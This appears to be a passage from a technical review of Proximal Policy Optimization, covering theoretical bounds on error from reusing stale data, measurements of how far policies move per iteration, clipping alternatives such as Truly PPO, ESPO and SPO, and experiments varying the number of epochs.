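In one of their proofs, both policies run side by side. Let α be the largest total variation distance between them in any state, where this distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. (In the two-route example, raising B from 0.30 to 0.44 gives a distance of 0.14.) With suitably shared random numbers, the two policies pick the same action at least a fraction 1 − α of the time, so by step t they have chosen different actions in at most a fraction tα of rollouts. Only those rollouts can add error to the surrogate. The error in each is limited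 because a policy this close to the old one has an average advantage of at most 2αA_max in any state. The error at step t is therefore at most 4tα²A_max. The discounted sum of these bounds over all steps is 4γA_max α² / (1 − γ)², and α² is never larger than KL_max.

The error therefore grows with the square of α, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to α, so a small enough step in a good direction always helps.

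At a discount factor of 0.99, however, C is 39,600 times A_max. In the Hopper run from the 2017 PPO paper, the average KL divergence after the first iteration was about 0.02. The largest divergence can't be smaller than the average, so the penalty is at least 792 A_max, while a divergence of 0.02 limits the surrogate gain to about 20 A_max. The theorem thus allows the return to fall by more than 770 A_max. But no update can lower the return by more than 100 A_max, since each step loses at most A_max and the discounted weights of the steps add up to 100, so the theorem rules out nothing at this step size. It could guarantee an improvement only if the divergence were below about 0.000013, and even then only for the best possible surrogate gain.

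Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that a penalty of this size would make the steps very small. TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. This allows larger steps, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) filled this gap with a bound that uses the average. If the average divergence is at most δ, a TRPO step can lower the return by at most

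√(2δ) · γA_new / (1 − γ)²

where A_new is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. This justifies TRPO's constraint in principle, since a small enough δ makes the worst loss as small as one likes. With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, though, the limit is 1,980 A_new, and the largest loss that could possibly happen is 100 A_new. The bound becomes informative only when δ is below about 0.00005.

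Schulman and colleagues point out that if the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, the return can't fall, whichever states the policy visits. This follows from the performance-difference identity. Every state in the two-door example satisfied this condition, so the surrogate got the size of the gain wrong but not its sign. With a neural network and estimated advantages, an update will nearly always make the average advantage negative in some states, and the new policy may visit those states more often.

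*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes a more optimistic result about clipping. The clipped surrogate meets the conditions of mirror learning, a general theory that guarantees steady improvement and convergence. However, the theory assumes that each update finds the exact optimum of the objective, which a few hundred noisy gradient steps on a network shared by all states don't do.

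### A bias that grows with distance

Döring and colleagues set TRPO's argument aside and compared gradients instead of returns. If θ_old denotes the parameters at the start of an iteration and θ the current ones, their main estimate is

| ∇J(θ) − g(θ, θ_old) | ≤ R · | θ − θ_old |

where g is PPO's gradient averaged over all possible data. The right-hand side is zero at the first step and grows in proportion to the distance from the starting point.

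The proof bounds each source of error in proportion to the change in the parameters. A small change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by at most a proportional amount. The change in the visited states at step t is at most the sum of the changes in action probabilities before t, so it has a proportional bound too. The share of samples whose ratio has left the clip range is at most 2/ε times the total variation distance between the old and new policies, so the effect of clipping is bounded in the same way.

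The constant is

R = Π² r_max · [ 8Tγ / (1 − γ)³ + (2T / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 1/ε) ]

where T is the length of a rollout, r_max the largest reward and Π the largest possible gradient of a log-probability. For T = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the first term in the brackets is about 7.9 billion and the second is 1.2 million. The second term comes from clipping, so nearly all of the bound comes from the omitted corrections. Döring and colleagues themselves describe their constants as huge and say that the results offer insight into structure and not practical settings.

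### How many steps to take on one batch

The bias estimate leads to a trade-off in the number of steps per iteration. Suppose PPO could compute its average gradient exactly, and let it run for C iterations of K steps each with learning rate η. Döring and colleagues proved that at some point in the run, the squared length of the true gradient is at most

2Δ / (ηCK) + η²K²R²G² / 3

This formula is slightly simplified. Δ is the gap between the initial return and the best achievable one, and G is an upper limit on the length of PPO's gradient. A gradient near zero means the policy is close to a point where small changes no longer help. The first term falls as K grows because more steps make more progress, while the second rises with K² because later steps have more bias.

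To see the trade-off with simple made-up numbers, let the first term be 1/K and the second 0.0005K².

| Steps per iteration | Progress term | Bias term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Ten steps are best here. If we halve the learning rate, 20 steps become best and the bound is still 0.15, because the formula depends on η and K only through their product. Extra steps on the same data can therefore make up for a learning rate that is too small.

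Extra steps on the same batch don't always help. Döring and colleagues give the example of maximizing −x², where a single gradient step of the right size reaches the maximum and any further biased step can only do harm. Their formula implies that the best K shrinks as training gets longer, halving when the number of iterations grows eightfold. With the best K, the bound falls in proportion to C^(−2/3), which is slower than the 1/C rate for one step per batch with the ideal learning rate. On this analysis, reuse helps most in short runs, far from the optimum, with cautious learning rates. Cautious learning rates are common, since nobody knows the ideal one in advance.

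### Convergence with reshuffled minibatches

In practice, PPO estimates its gradients from a batch. After the first step, the parameters depend on that batch, so it is no longer an independent sample for estimating the next gradient. Döring and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each transition's gradient with its gradient at the start of the iteration. Each epoch uses every transition once, so these starting gradients add up to the full-batch gradient, which is an unbiased estimate apart from the critic's errors.

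This led to a convergence theorem for PPO with several epochs of reshuffled minibatches. Döring and colleagues knew of no earlier one that covered this kind of reuse. With K now the number of epochs and m the number of minibatches in each, the theorem limits the expected squared gradient, at the best point of the run, to

2Δ / (ηCKm) + c₁η²K²m² + c₂ηKm/ε + 12σ²/N + 12T²Π²δ²

The first three terms repeat the trade-off between progress and bias, with a separate term for clipping. The last two don't depend on the learning rate or the length of the run. One comes from the noise in a batch of N transitions, and the other from a possible systematic error of size δ in the critic's advantage estimates.

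The theorem makes several assumptions that PPO doesn't meet:

- It drops every sample whose ratio leaves the clip range. PPO keeps the samples that would pull the policy back.
- It assumes a critic whose error always stays below δ, without showing that training produces one.
- It covers finite sets of states and actions and limits the gradient of the log-probabilities. The bell-shaped policies common in robot control break that limit.
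- It uses plain gradient steps, whereas most implementations use Adam.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (October 2026) closes two of these gaps by analysing PPO's actual clipping rule and a critic that learns alongside the policy. But it assumes the limit κ on the average KL divergence mentioned in the previous section, and it recomputes the advantages with the latest critic before every step, which standard PPO doesn't do.

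The remaining error in this analysis has three parts, two of which come from policy drift and clipping. Drift contributes an amount proportional to κ(1 + √H)², where H is the episode length, and clipping contributes an amount proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², with the same proportionality factor. For H = 1,000 and ε = 0.2, the multipliers of κ are about 1,060 and 36, so drift again contributes more than clipping. Both contributions go to zero as κ does.

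The third part comes from fitting the policy to one finite batch. In the general theorem, it starts to shrink only when the number of rollouts in the batch exceeds a quarter of the number of possible rollouts, which no realistic batch does. A more useful version exists for small problems in which the critic is a table. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a PPO run that violates them may still converge.

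### Putting the dropped ratios back

The bounds describe the worst case. Siboni examined how much omitting the state correction matters in particular tasks. In the test with sequences of six symbols, PPO's average gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the true gradient. The full correction removed this error, but its weights were so uneven that 100 rollouts carried about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

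That test used extreme conditions, though. Its KL divergence of 0.33 was about 16 times that of the Hopper update, and Siboni made the new policy by adding random noise to the old one rather than by training.

The result also depended on the reward, which was based only on whether the last symbol was B. The old policy was almost uniform, so earlier symbols hardly affected the chance of ending in B and had advantages close to zero. After the random changes, some beginnings made a final B more likely than others did, so the true gradient pointed towards making those beginnings more likely. PPO's gradient still used the old advantages and mostly left this out. With a different reward, which depended on the first symbol and on every symbol after it, the cosine at the largest drift was 0.95.

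A poor cosine didn't necessarily slow learning either. When Siboni trained policies on the last-symbol reward, the correction gave no advantage. The best policy always ends in B, so once the policy has learned this, how it begins no longer matters. Under Siboni's analysis, the correction should speed up learning only if late actions still affect the reward and the right late action depends on earlier ones.

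An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, supports this. Siboni had the model fill in a record with six slots and compared PPO to the mild correction (power 0.1) from the two-door test. When the correct last entry depended on the first, the correction raised the average success rate over iterations 2 to 8 by 6.7 percentage points and helped in all 16 pairs of runs. When only the last entry counted, it raised the rate by 1.9 points and helped in 8 of the 16 pairs. In both cases, both methods were close to perfect by iteration 10.

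### The scheduling experiments

Siboni then studied factory scheduling, where a policy assigns jobs to machines one decision at a time and usually receives a reward of 1 if everything finishes by a deadline. When the order of the decisions is fixed, only one sequence of decisions leads to each partial schedule, so the correction is exact.

At settings from published work, the correction beat PPO in only 4 of 60 paired comparisons. After a complete update, the product of ratios over a schedule of 50 decisions typically differed from 1 by about half a percent, so there was almost nothing to correct and the correction only added noise.

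Siboni next made the updates much more aggressive, with higher learning rates, looser clipping and 12 epochs instead of 3. With a hard deadline, the correction lowered the final on-time rate by 5.2 percentage points at the mildest of these settings and raised it by 9.0 points at the strongest. But these settings had already cut PPO's on-time rate from 96% to between 5% and 11%. With an easier deadline, the correction had no consistent benefit, apparently because PPO could recover from its errors with the next fresh batch.

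The correction helped when used only early in training. On a small scheduling task, using it for the first 50 of 200 iterations raised the on-time rate, averaged over training, by 0.028, while using it throughout lowered that average by 0.023.

The largest gains came when Siboni also raised the number of epochs to 30 during those first 50 iterations. A third group of runs had the extra epochs without the correction, to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives differences in the average on-time rate over training.

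| Task | Deadline | Extra epochs only, compared with PPO | Extra epochs and correction, compared with PPO | Added by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flow shop | – | +0.064 | +0.087 | +0.023 |
| Hard flow shop | Loose | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.018 |
| Hard flow shop | Medium | −0.005 | +0.034 | +0.039 |
| Hard flow shop | Tight | +0.026 | +0.114 | +0.087 |
| Job shop | Loose | +0.033 | +0.040 | +0.006 |
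| Job shop | Medium | −0.264 | +0.100 | +0.364 |
| Job shop | Tight | −0.060 | −0.110 | −0.050 |

(In a flow shop, every job passes through the machines in the same order. In a job shop, each job has its own route.)

The hard flow shop provides the best evidence. It had 24 to 48 runs per deadline, and the correction contributed more as the deadline tightened. On the easy flow shop, the correction's share of the gain wasn't statistically significant. The job shop's large figure, +0.364, is based on six runs and arises mainly because the runs with extra epochs without the correction collapsed. The corrected runs' lead over ordinary PPO in that row wasn't significant.

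These results suggest that omitting the correction adds little error at ordinary settings. The omission starts to matter when PPO reuses data much more heavily than usual on a task where early decisions determine which later ones are right.

### Data from several past policies

If the error stays small when policies are close, one could also reuse data from earlier iterations. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) extends the average-divergence bound to a mixture of batches from the last M policies. The penalty then depends on the average distance between the new policy and the policies that collected the data, so older batches add more to it.

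Queeney and colleagues also connected the penalty to clipping. The average total variation distance between two policies equals half the average of |w − 1|, where w is the probability ratio. If clipping kept every ratio within 0.2 of 1, the distance would be at most 0.1. Clipping doesn't guarantee this, so they call it a heuristic for controlling the penalty. In the two-route example, the distance reached 0.14. Even a distance of 0.1 would give a penalty of 1,980 A_new at a discount factor of 0.99, which is the same as for TRPO with δ = 0.02 and too large to be informative. They concede that the constant may be too large for practical guarantees.

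Their algorithm, GePPO, changes PPO in four ways:

- Each update uses the newest batch together with some older ones.
- The clip range for an old sample is centred on the ratio that the sample has at the start of the update, which for old data is no longer 1.
- The range is narrower. A batch from i iterations ago is i + 1 updates away from the new policy, so ε is divided by the average of i + 1 to keep the worst-case loss the same as in PPO. With equal weight on three batches, 0.2 becomes 0.1.
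- The learning rate falls when the measured distance exceeds ε/2 and rises when the distance is well below it.

The surrogate also needs the current policy's advantages, which GePPO estimates from old data with V-trace, a method that reweights past experience.

Queeney and colleagues trained GePPO and PPO for a million steps on six simulated robots, with five runs each. GePPO collected 1,024 transitions per update instead of PPO's 2,048, so it made twice as many updates, each half as large.

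| Robot | Final score, PPO | Final score, GePPO | Steps GePPO needed to match PPO's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 136 | 195 | 230,000 |
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,450 | 410,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,223 | 3,903 | 540,000 |
| Walker2d | 3,041 | 3,502 | 630,000 |
| Ant | 1,227 | 1,576 | 790,000 |
| Humanoid | 972 | 1,345 | 850,000 |

GePPO did better than PPO on every robot, so data from several earlier policies can be useful if the updates shrink to match. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the older data, because GePPO also changed the learning-rate rule and the advantage estimates.

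GePPO's learning-rate rule may account for much of its advantage over PPO. On Walker2d, PPO's policy moved further per update as training went on, and by the end the distance was almost 40% above the intended 0.1. With a wider network, PPO's updates grew even larger and its performance declined over time, while GePPO stayed near its target distance and kept improving.

### Where learning comes to rest

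The theorems are too loose to estimate the size of PPO's error in a given run, but they do establish what happens as the updates get smaller. If the gradients are exact, any point where the ordinary policy gradient is zero is also a stationary point of PPO, however many epochs it runs. The first step of each iteration uses the true gradient, so at such a point the policy doesn't move. All the ratios then stay at 1, and every later step has the same zero gradient.

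The converse holds for small updates. If the true gradient isn't zero, the bias estimate of Döring and colleagues implies that all the steps of a short enough iteration point in nearly the same direction, so they can't cancel out and the policy keeps changing. Reuse alone therefore doesn't change where learning can stop, as long as the updates are small. By contrast, the convergence theorem's term for systematic error in the advantages doesn't shrink with the step size, and it would be there even with only one step per batch.

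The mathematics is less complete for real batches, since the noise term in that theorem doesn't go to zero with the step size either. This may be a weakness of the proof. When an algorithm takes one step per batch, small steps average the noise out.

Reuse can still affect where a run converges. Siboni trained a small transformer on a task in which the correct last symbol depended on the first. PPO solved it in 7 of 10 runs, and PPO with a mild correction solved it in all 10. The failed runs had settled on a wrong first symbol within ten iterations. After that, no rollout in the batch earned a reward, so the policy had no learning signal.

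## Measurements of how far the policy moves in one iteration

The theorems can't determine how far the policy moves in a real PPO run, so several groups have measured it. They compared the policy at the end of an iteration with the policy that collected the data, using the probability ratios of the recorded actions, the KL divergence, or both. The ratios regularly leave the clip range, but the average KL divergence usually stays small when the learning rate and other settings are well tuned.

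### First measurements on simulated robots

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained PPO and TRPO agents on MuJoCo robots in *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?*, later retitled *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. Every 25 iterations, they logged the largest ratio in the batch and both the mean and the largest KL divergence over the recorded states.

On Humanoid, a simulated human-like robot, PPO's largest ratio was consistently above the clip limit. TRPO's ratios also became large, but TRPO doesn't try to limit them. TRPO kept the mean KL divergence within its limit, but the largest divergence in a single state was several orders of magnitude higher. TRPO's original guarantee depends on that largest value, so the guarantee is even less informative in practice than the mean suggests. The results were similar on rollouts that the update hadn't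 used.

Ilyas and colleagues also measured how noisy the gradient is before any data go stale. For a fixed policy, they compared gradient estimates from independent batches with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. At the usual batch size of about 2,000, the estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the near-exact gradient and with each other, even while the agents were still improving. So the first step of an iteration can point in a poor direction, even though it is unbiased apart from the critic's errors, and staleness then adds to an already large error.

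Another test compared the policy's surrogate reward with its true reward at points along the direction of an update, using a million state-action pairs to estimate them at each point. Early in training, the two rose together. Later, PPO's updates often raised the surrogate reward while lowering the true reward. Computing the updates from far more data mostly fixed the problem for TRPO but not for PPO, so noise in the batch can't fully explain it for PPO.

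These early PPO results should be read with some caution. The group later credited a colleague with finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO, and one important result changed. A stripped-down PPO failed to keep the mean KL divergence small in 2018 but succeeded in their next paper.

### Nine additions in the standard code

That next paper was by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They found nine features in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the 2017 paper had omitted or mentioned only as details:

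1. Value clipping limits how far the critic's estimates move from their previous values.
2. Reward scaling divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum.
3. Orthogonal initialization sets the network's starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning-rate annealing shrinks the learning rate during training on some tasks.
5. Reward clipping cuts off extreme rewards, usually at ±5 or ±10.
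6. Observation normalization rescales the agent's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts off extreme inputs, usually at ±10.
8. The networks use hyperbolic tangent activations between their layers.
9. Gradient clipping scales down any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Engstrom and colleagues compared full PPO with PPO-M, a minimal version that has the clipped objective but none of these additions. On Humanoid, PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all exceeded the ratio limit but controlled the mean KL divergence well relative to TRPO's limit of 0.07. PPO-M's divergence rose gradually during training, while full PPO's peaked about halfway through and then fell. Since both versions use the clipped objective, the additions must have changed how far the policy moved.

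Their explanation is that clipping doesn't limit the first gradient step. The size of that step depends on the optimizer and on how steep the surrogate is, and a large enough step can carry the policy far outside the clip range.

They then tested how much the additions contribute to reward. For the first four, they trained PPO with all 16 combinations on Humanoid and Walker2d, a two-legged walker, with five runs per combination at the best learning rate. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward. A larger experiment gave TRPO the additions too, and also removed clipping from PPO:

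| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions (PPO-M) | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Each score averages at least 80 agents, so this is much stronger evidence than the 2017 comparison, which used three runs per task. Without the additions, PPO and TRPO scored about the same on Walker2d and Hopper, and the additions improved both algorithms. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the additions matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The Walker2d and Hopper results support this, but the Humanoid results are less clear. On Humanoid, the additions raised PPO's score by 132 points, while TRPO with the additions scored 224 points higher than PPO with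 them.

The version without clipping matched full PPO on Humanoid but scored 6% lower on Hopper and 13% lower on Walker2d. It also had a tuning advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of additions but used the standard combination for PPO.

In the 2017 comparison, by contrast, the unclipped objective averaged worse than a random policy. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. The best learning rates for the unclipped version were 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those for PPO. On Walker2d, the unclipped version used 0.0000725 and PPO used 0.0004. Both made ten passes over each batch, so the unclipped version reused its data as often as PPO but took smaller steps.

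### Why the ratio and the KL divergence disagree

It may seem contradictory that the ratios break their limit while the KL divergence stays small. The KL divergence in a state is

KL(π_old, π_new) = sum over actions of π_old(a) · log(π_old(a) / π_new(a))

Each action counts in proportion to its old probability, so a rare action can change by a large factor and add very little. Suppose an action goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.005 and the other actions shrink slightly to make room. Its ratio is 5, but the KL divergence in that state is only about 0.0024. In the two-route example, where B went from 0.30 to 0.44, the largest ratio was much smaller and the divergence much larger:

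| Measure | Rare action, 0.001 to 0.005 | Route B, 0.30 to 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 5 | 1.47 |
| KL divergence | 0.0024 | 0.041 |
| Total variation distance | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| Variance of the ratio | 0.016 | 0.093 |

(The last row is also known as the χ² divergence. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes limiting this variance instead of clipping, so that samples with large ratios still contribute to the gradient.)

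The largest ratio describes a single sample. It affects the noise in the update, because a sample with a ratio of 5 has five times its original weight in the surrogate. For staleness, the averaged measures are usually more informative, since a rare action in one state has little effect on which states the policy visits. But small changes add up if they occur in every state. Over a rollout of 1,000 steps, raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.005 at every step raises the chance that it happens at least once from 63% to 99%.

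A simple calculation shows what ratios to expect in robot control, where policies usually draw actions from a bell curve. Suppose an update shifts the centre of the curve by d standard deviations in every state and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is then d²/2, and the logarithm of the ratio is normally distributed with mean −d²/2 and standard deviation d. For a batch of 2,048 actions, this gives:

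| KL divergence | Share of ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 | Typical largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 31% | 1.9 |
| 0.07 | 59% | 3.3 |

A KL divergence of 0.07, TRPO's limit, would put more than half of the probability ratios outside PPO's clip range, even if the policy moved by the same amount in every state.

Wang and colleagues measured that share by training PPO with ε = 0.2 on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs per task, and recording the ratios at the end of every iteration. On Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher (a simulated two-jointed arm), over 30% of the ratios were outside the range. An even shift with a divergence of 0.02 would produce about the same share, so the policy need not have moved far. The largest ratios exceeded 4, which is harder to explain by an even shift and suggests that the policy moved much further in some states than in others. The largest KL divergence in any state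 also grew during training.

A small KL divergence does limit how common large ratios can be. According to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, the share of actions whose ratio differs from 1 by at least δ is at most √(2 · KL)/δ. With a divergence of 0.02, at most 7% of ratios can be 4 or higher, though the bound doesn't limit how large those ratios are.

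### Why ratios escape the clip range

Other samples can push an already clipped ratio further outside the clipping range because all states share the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found that their condition for this to happen held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task.

Momentum adds to the movement. With its usual setting, the Adam optimizer keeps 90% of its running average of past gradients at each step, so if every sample's gradient became zero, the policy would keep moving in the same direction, by 0.9 of a step, then 0.81 and so on. Without Adam's other adjustments, these further steps would add up to nine full steps.

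Once a ratio has left the clip range, the gradient from its own sample doesn't move it back. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this for the clipped term. Unless the clipped term has the same best solution as the unclipped one, it has infinitely many best solutions, and only one lies within the clip range.

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks with standard settings and varying numbers of epochs. In some long runs, nearly all the neurons in the policy network's last hidden layer stopped responding, and the policy ended up with the same action probabilities in every state. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the MuJoCo tasks. Clipping didn't prevent this, and it worked less reliably as the network's representations of different states became more alike. When two states have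 nearly the same representation, a gradient from one changes the policy in both through the shared parameters, so clipping a sample from one state does little to keep the policy there from moving.

### Pulling the policy back or stopping early

Wang and colleagues tested two changes to clipping. The first, rollback, gives clipped samples a gradient that pushes their ratios back toward the clipping range, at 30% of the normal strength on most tasks. The second clips a sample when the KL divergence in its state passes a limit, regardless of its ratio. Truly PPO combines the two by applying a KL penalty in a state once the divergence there passes 0.03 and the sample's surrogate has improved.

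With rollback, far fewer ratios left the range, and the KL-based methods had smaller divergences than PPO. Truly PPO's average reward over the last 40% of training episodes was 25% higher than PPO's on Walker2d (4,085 against 3,276) and 15% higher on Hopper, but 6% lower on Swimmer. Truly PPO reached a reward of 3,000 on Walker2d after 244,000 steps, while PPO took 454,000.

Wang and colleagues also widened the clip range to ε = 0.6 and, in another test, removed clipping. The ratios and divergences became much larger, and training failed on every task. They concluded that clipping is indispensable, which seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' successful runs without it. But Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0003 for these tasks, whereas Engstrom and colleagues tuned the rate separately for the unclipped version. Both results make sense if training needs some limit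 on how far the policy moves, and either clipping or smaller steps can provide it.

Another option is to stop the iteration early. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* introduces Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), which removes clipping and checks the average of |w − 1| over a sample of the data after each round of updates. If this average exceeds 0.25, ESPO ends the iteration and collects new data. The average is twice the total variation distance, so the threshold corresponds to a distance of about 0.125. The policy can still move past this threshold, because ESPO checks only after updating.

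The paper first shows the problem on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Even with a decreasing learning rate and a clip range of 0.1, the best of those tested, PPO's ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.5. Over five runs per task, ESPO did much better than PPO and TRPO on Ant, Humanoid, Walker2d and a task where the humanoid has to stand up. It also did better on three humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots.

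PPO with clipping improved considerably on four MuJoCo tasks when early stopping was added at an estimated KL divergence of 0.01, and its ratios stayed bounded. This makes it hard to attribute ESPO's success to removing clipping.

In a direct comparison using ESPO's unclipped objective, stopping at an average ratio deviation of 0.25 worked better than stopping at a KL divergence of 0.05. If the policy shifted evenly in all states, as in the bell-curve calculation, the two rules would stop training at almost the same point. In practice, the average deviation was much smaller in the runs with the KL rule, probably because large changes in a few states accounted for most of the KL divergence while the policy had barely moved elsewhere.

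### A penalty with no flat region

*Simple Policy Optimization* (SPO) keeps a fixed number of epochs but replaces the clipped objective with

average over the batch of wₜ Âₜ − (|Âₜ| / 2ε) · (wₜ − 1)²

This objective is highest at a ratio of 1 + ε when the action's advantage is positive, and at 1 − ε when it is negative. Unlike PPO's objective, it decreases if the ratio moves further from 1. With an advantage of +2 and ε = 0.2, its gradient with respect to the ratio is +2 at a ratio of 1, zero at 1.2 and −3 at 1.5.

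The experiments compared PPO and SPO on six MuJoCo tasks with policy networks of three and seven layers, using five runs for each. The main measurement was again the average of |w − 1| over a batch, and the table shows the highest value during training:

| Policy network | PPO | SPO | Tasks on which SPO earned more reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 0.16 to 0.23 on four tasks; 2,547 and 3,690 on the others | 0.07 to 0.18 | 3 of 6 |
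| 7 layers | 113 to 4,019 | 0.16 to 0.19 | 6 of 6 |

The huge values don't measure the distance between the policies. The average of |w − 1| over all possible actions can't exceed 2, because the total variation distance is at most 1. An average of 548 over a batch of 2,048 means that some recorded actions had enormous ratios, and a single ratio of about 1.1 million would be enough to produce that average. Such values still indicate that the update was badly out of control for at least part of the batch.

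SPO had no clear advantage on the four tasks where PPO's deviation stayed low. PPO earned more reward on three of them and less on the fourth. The seven-layer results strongly favour SPO, but the deeper networks used the same settings as the shallower ones, and PPO might have done better with a smaller learning rate. Like clipping, SPO checks only the recorded actions.

### Recent measurements on MuJoCo

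The SPO experiments, published in 2025, confirm that clipping alone can fail to control the ratios. They used version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks, whereas Engstrom and colleagues used version 2. On four tasks with the smaller network, PPO kept the average movement modest, as Engstrom and colleagues had found it could. The average deviation of the ratios from 1 on those tasks was 0.16 to 0.23, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.08 to 0.12. This is close to the upper limit of 0.1 that a clip range of 0.2 would guarantee if every ratio stayed within it.

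Karpel, Sabach and colleagues (2025), in *Directional-Clamp PPO*, recorded the ratio and advantage of every sample across all updates on seven version-4 MuJoCo tasks to see which direction the ratios moved. About 40% of actions with a positive advantage had become less likely, and about 35% of those with a negative advantage had become more likely. Both figures would be around 50% if the ratios moved at random, so the batch as a whole only moderately controls how any one sample's ratio moves. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that other samples can push a ratio further out.

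Most of these movements were small. Only 6% to 7% of samples exceeded the tolerance Karpel and colleagues set for harmful changes, though on HalfCheetah the figure reached 13% for actions with a positive advantage. Their method steepens the objective for those samples, so the gradient pulls them back harder. It cut the share of samples past the tolerance by about a third and earned more reward than PPO.

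Moving against the estimated advantage is sometimes correct, however. In the two-route example, completed trips along route A had a positive advantage estimate, but the policy was right to make A less likely because half of all trips ended in an interruption. Karpel and colleagues' measure would count every completed trip as a move in the wrong direction. Some of the 35% to 40% must come from noisy advantage estimates like these, but we can't tell how much from the ratios alone.

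## Experiments that vary how much data is reused

Knowing how far a policy moves in one iteration doesn't tell us whether the movement does any harm. Several groups tested this by changing the number of epochs, or by deliberately training PPO on old data, and comparing the rewards. More epochs usually help up to a point and then hurt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes this as a "K-epoch dilemma", in which extra epochs use the data more efficiently but also make them staler. Staleness is only one possible problem, though. Extra epochs could hurt for at least four reasons:

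- The gradient becomes biased, because the recorded states and advantages belong to the old policy.
- The gradient becomes noisier, because the probability ratios spread out and a few samples dominate the average.
- The policy overfits the batch and favours actions that did well only by luck.
- The network suffers lasting damage and learns less from later batches.

Each extra epoch can add to all four, so a drop in reward isn't enough to identify the cause.

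### One, three or ten epochs

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. For one experiment, they drew 2,000 random combinations of settings for each task and trained three agents with each combination. The number of epochs was 1, 3 or 10, and the learning rate, minibatch size and amount of data per iteration also varied. An agent's score was its average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners. For each number of epochs, they took the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score one would expect from 20 random choices of the other settings.

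Going over the data several times was crucial for learning from limited experience. According to the theory of Döring and colleagues, extra steps can make up for a learning rate that is too small. That probably isn't the whole explanation here, because the learning rates went up to 0.003, ten times the usual value, so agents that went over the data only once could have taken larger steps instead.

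A second experiment compared six policy objectives, again with 1, 3 or 10 epochs. The plain policy gradient and a version multiplied by the probability ratio (capped at a value between 1 and 2) did worse than the other four on every task. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to data going off-policy during the iteration, since the other four objectives all restrain the policy in some way. PPO's clipped objective was the best on four tasks and among the best on the fifth.

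### Separate reuse for the policy and the critic

Each epoch in these experiments trained both the policy and the critic, so the benefit could have come from either. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They first varied the number of epochs in ordinary PPO from one to six and found that three worked best.

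Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, it runs 32 iterations of PPO, with one epoch each for the policy and the critic, and keeps all the data. In the auxiliary phase, it makes six more passes over that data. These passes train the critic further. They also train the policy network to predict values through an extra output, while a KL penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. Each transition is therefore used for one epoch of policy training and seven epochs of critic training.

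When Cobbe and colleagues varied only the number of policy epochs, a single epoch was almost always best or close to it. With eight minibatches, a single epoch still includes seven off-policy steps. Extra auxiliary epochs generally helped, with gains levelling off at around six. They concluded that PPO does better with three epochs than with one only because its critic needs the additional training.

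Much older data also worked for the critic. By the auxiliary phase, the oldest targets came from a policy 32 iterations, or about two million environment steps, earlier. A likely reason is that the critic's task resembles supervised learning. Each state has a fixed target, and a target from a slightly older policy is only slightly wrong.

However, Cobbe and colleagues point out that more policy epochs would become useful if the learning rate were artificially low. Besides improving the critic, the auxiliary phase gives the policy network features that help to predict values. On Procgen, these shared features seemed to matter more than the critic's accuracy.

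The MuJoCo results are compatible with this explanation, because every extra epoch also trained the critic. But that study didn't vary the number of policy and critic epochs separately, so we don't know whether one policy epoch would have been enough on those tasks.

### Recomputing the advantages

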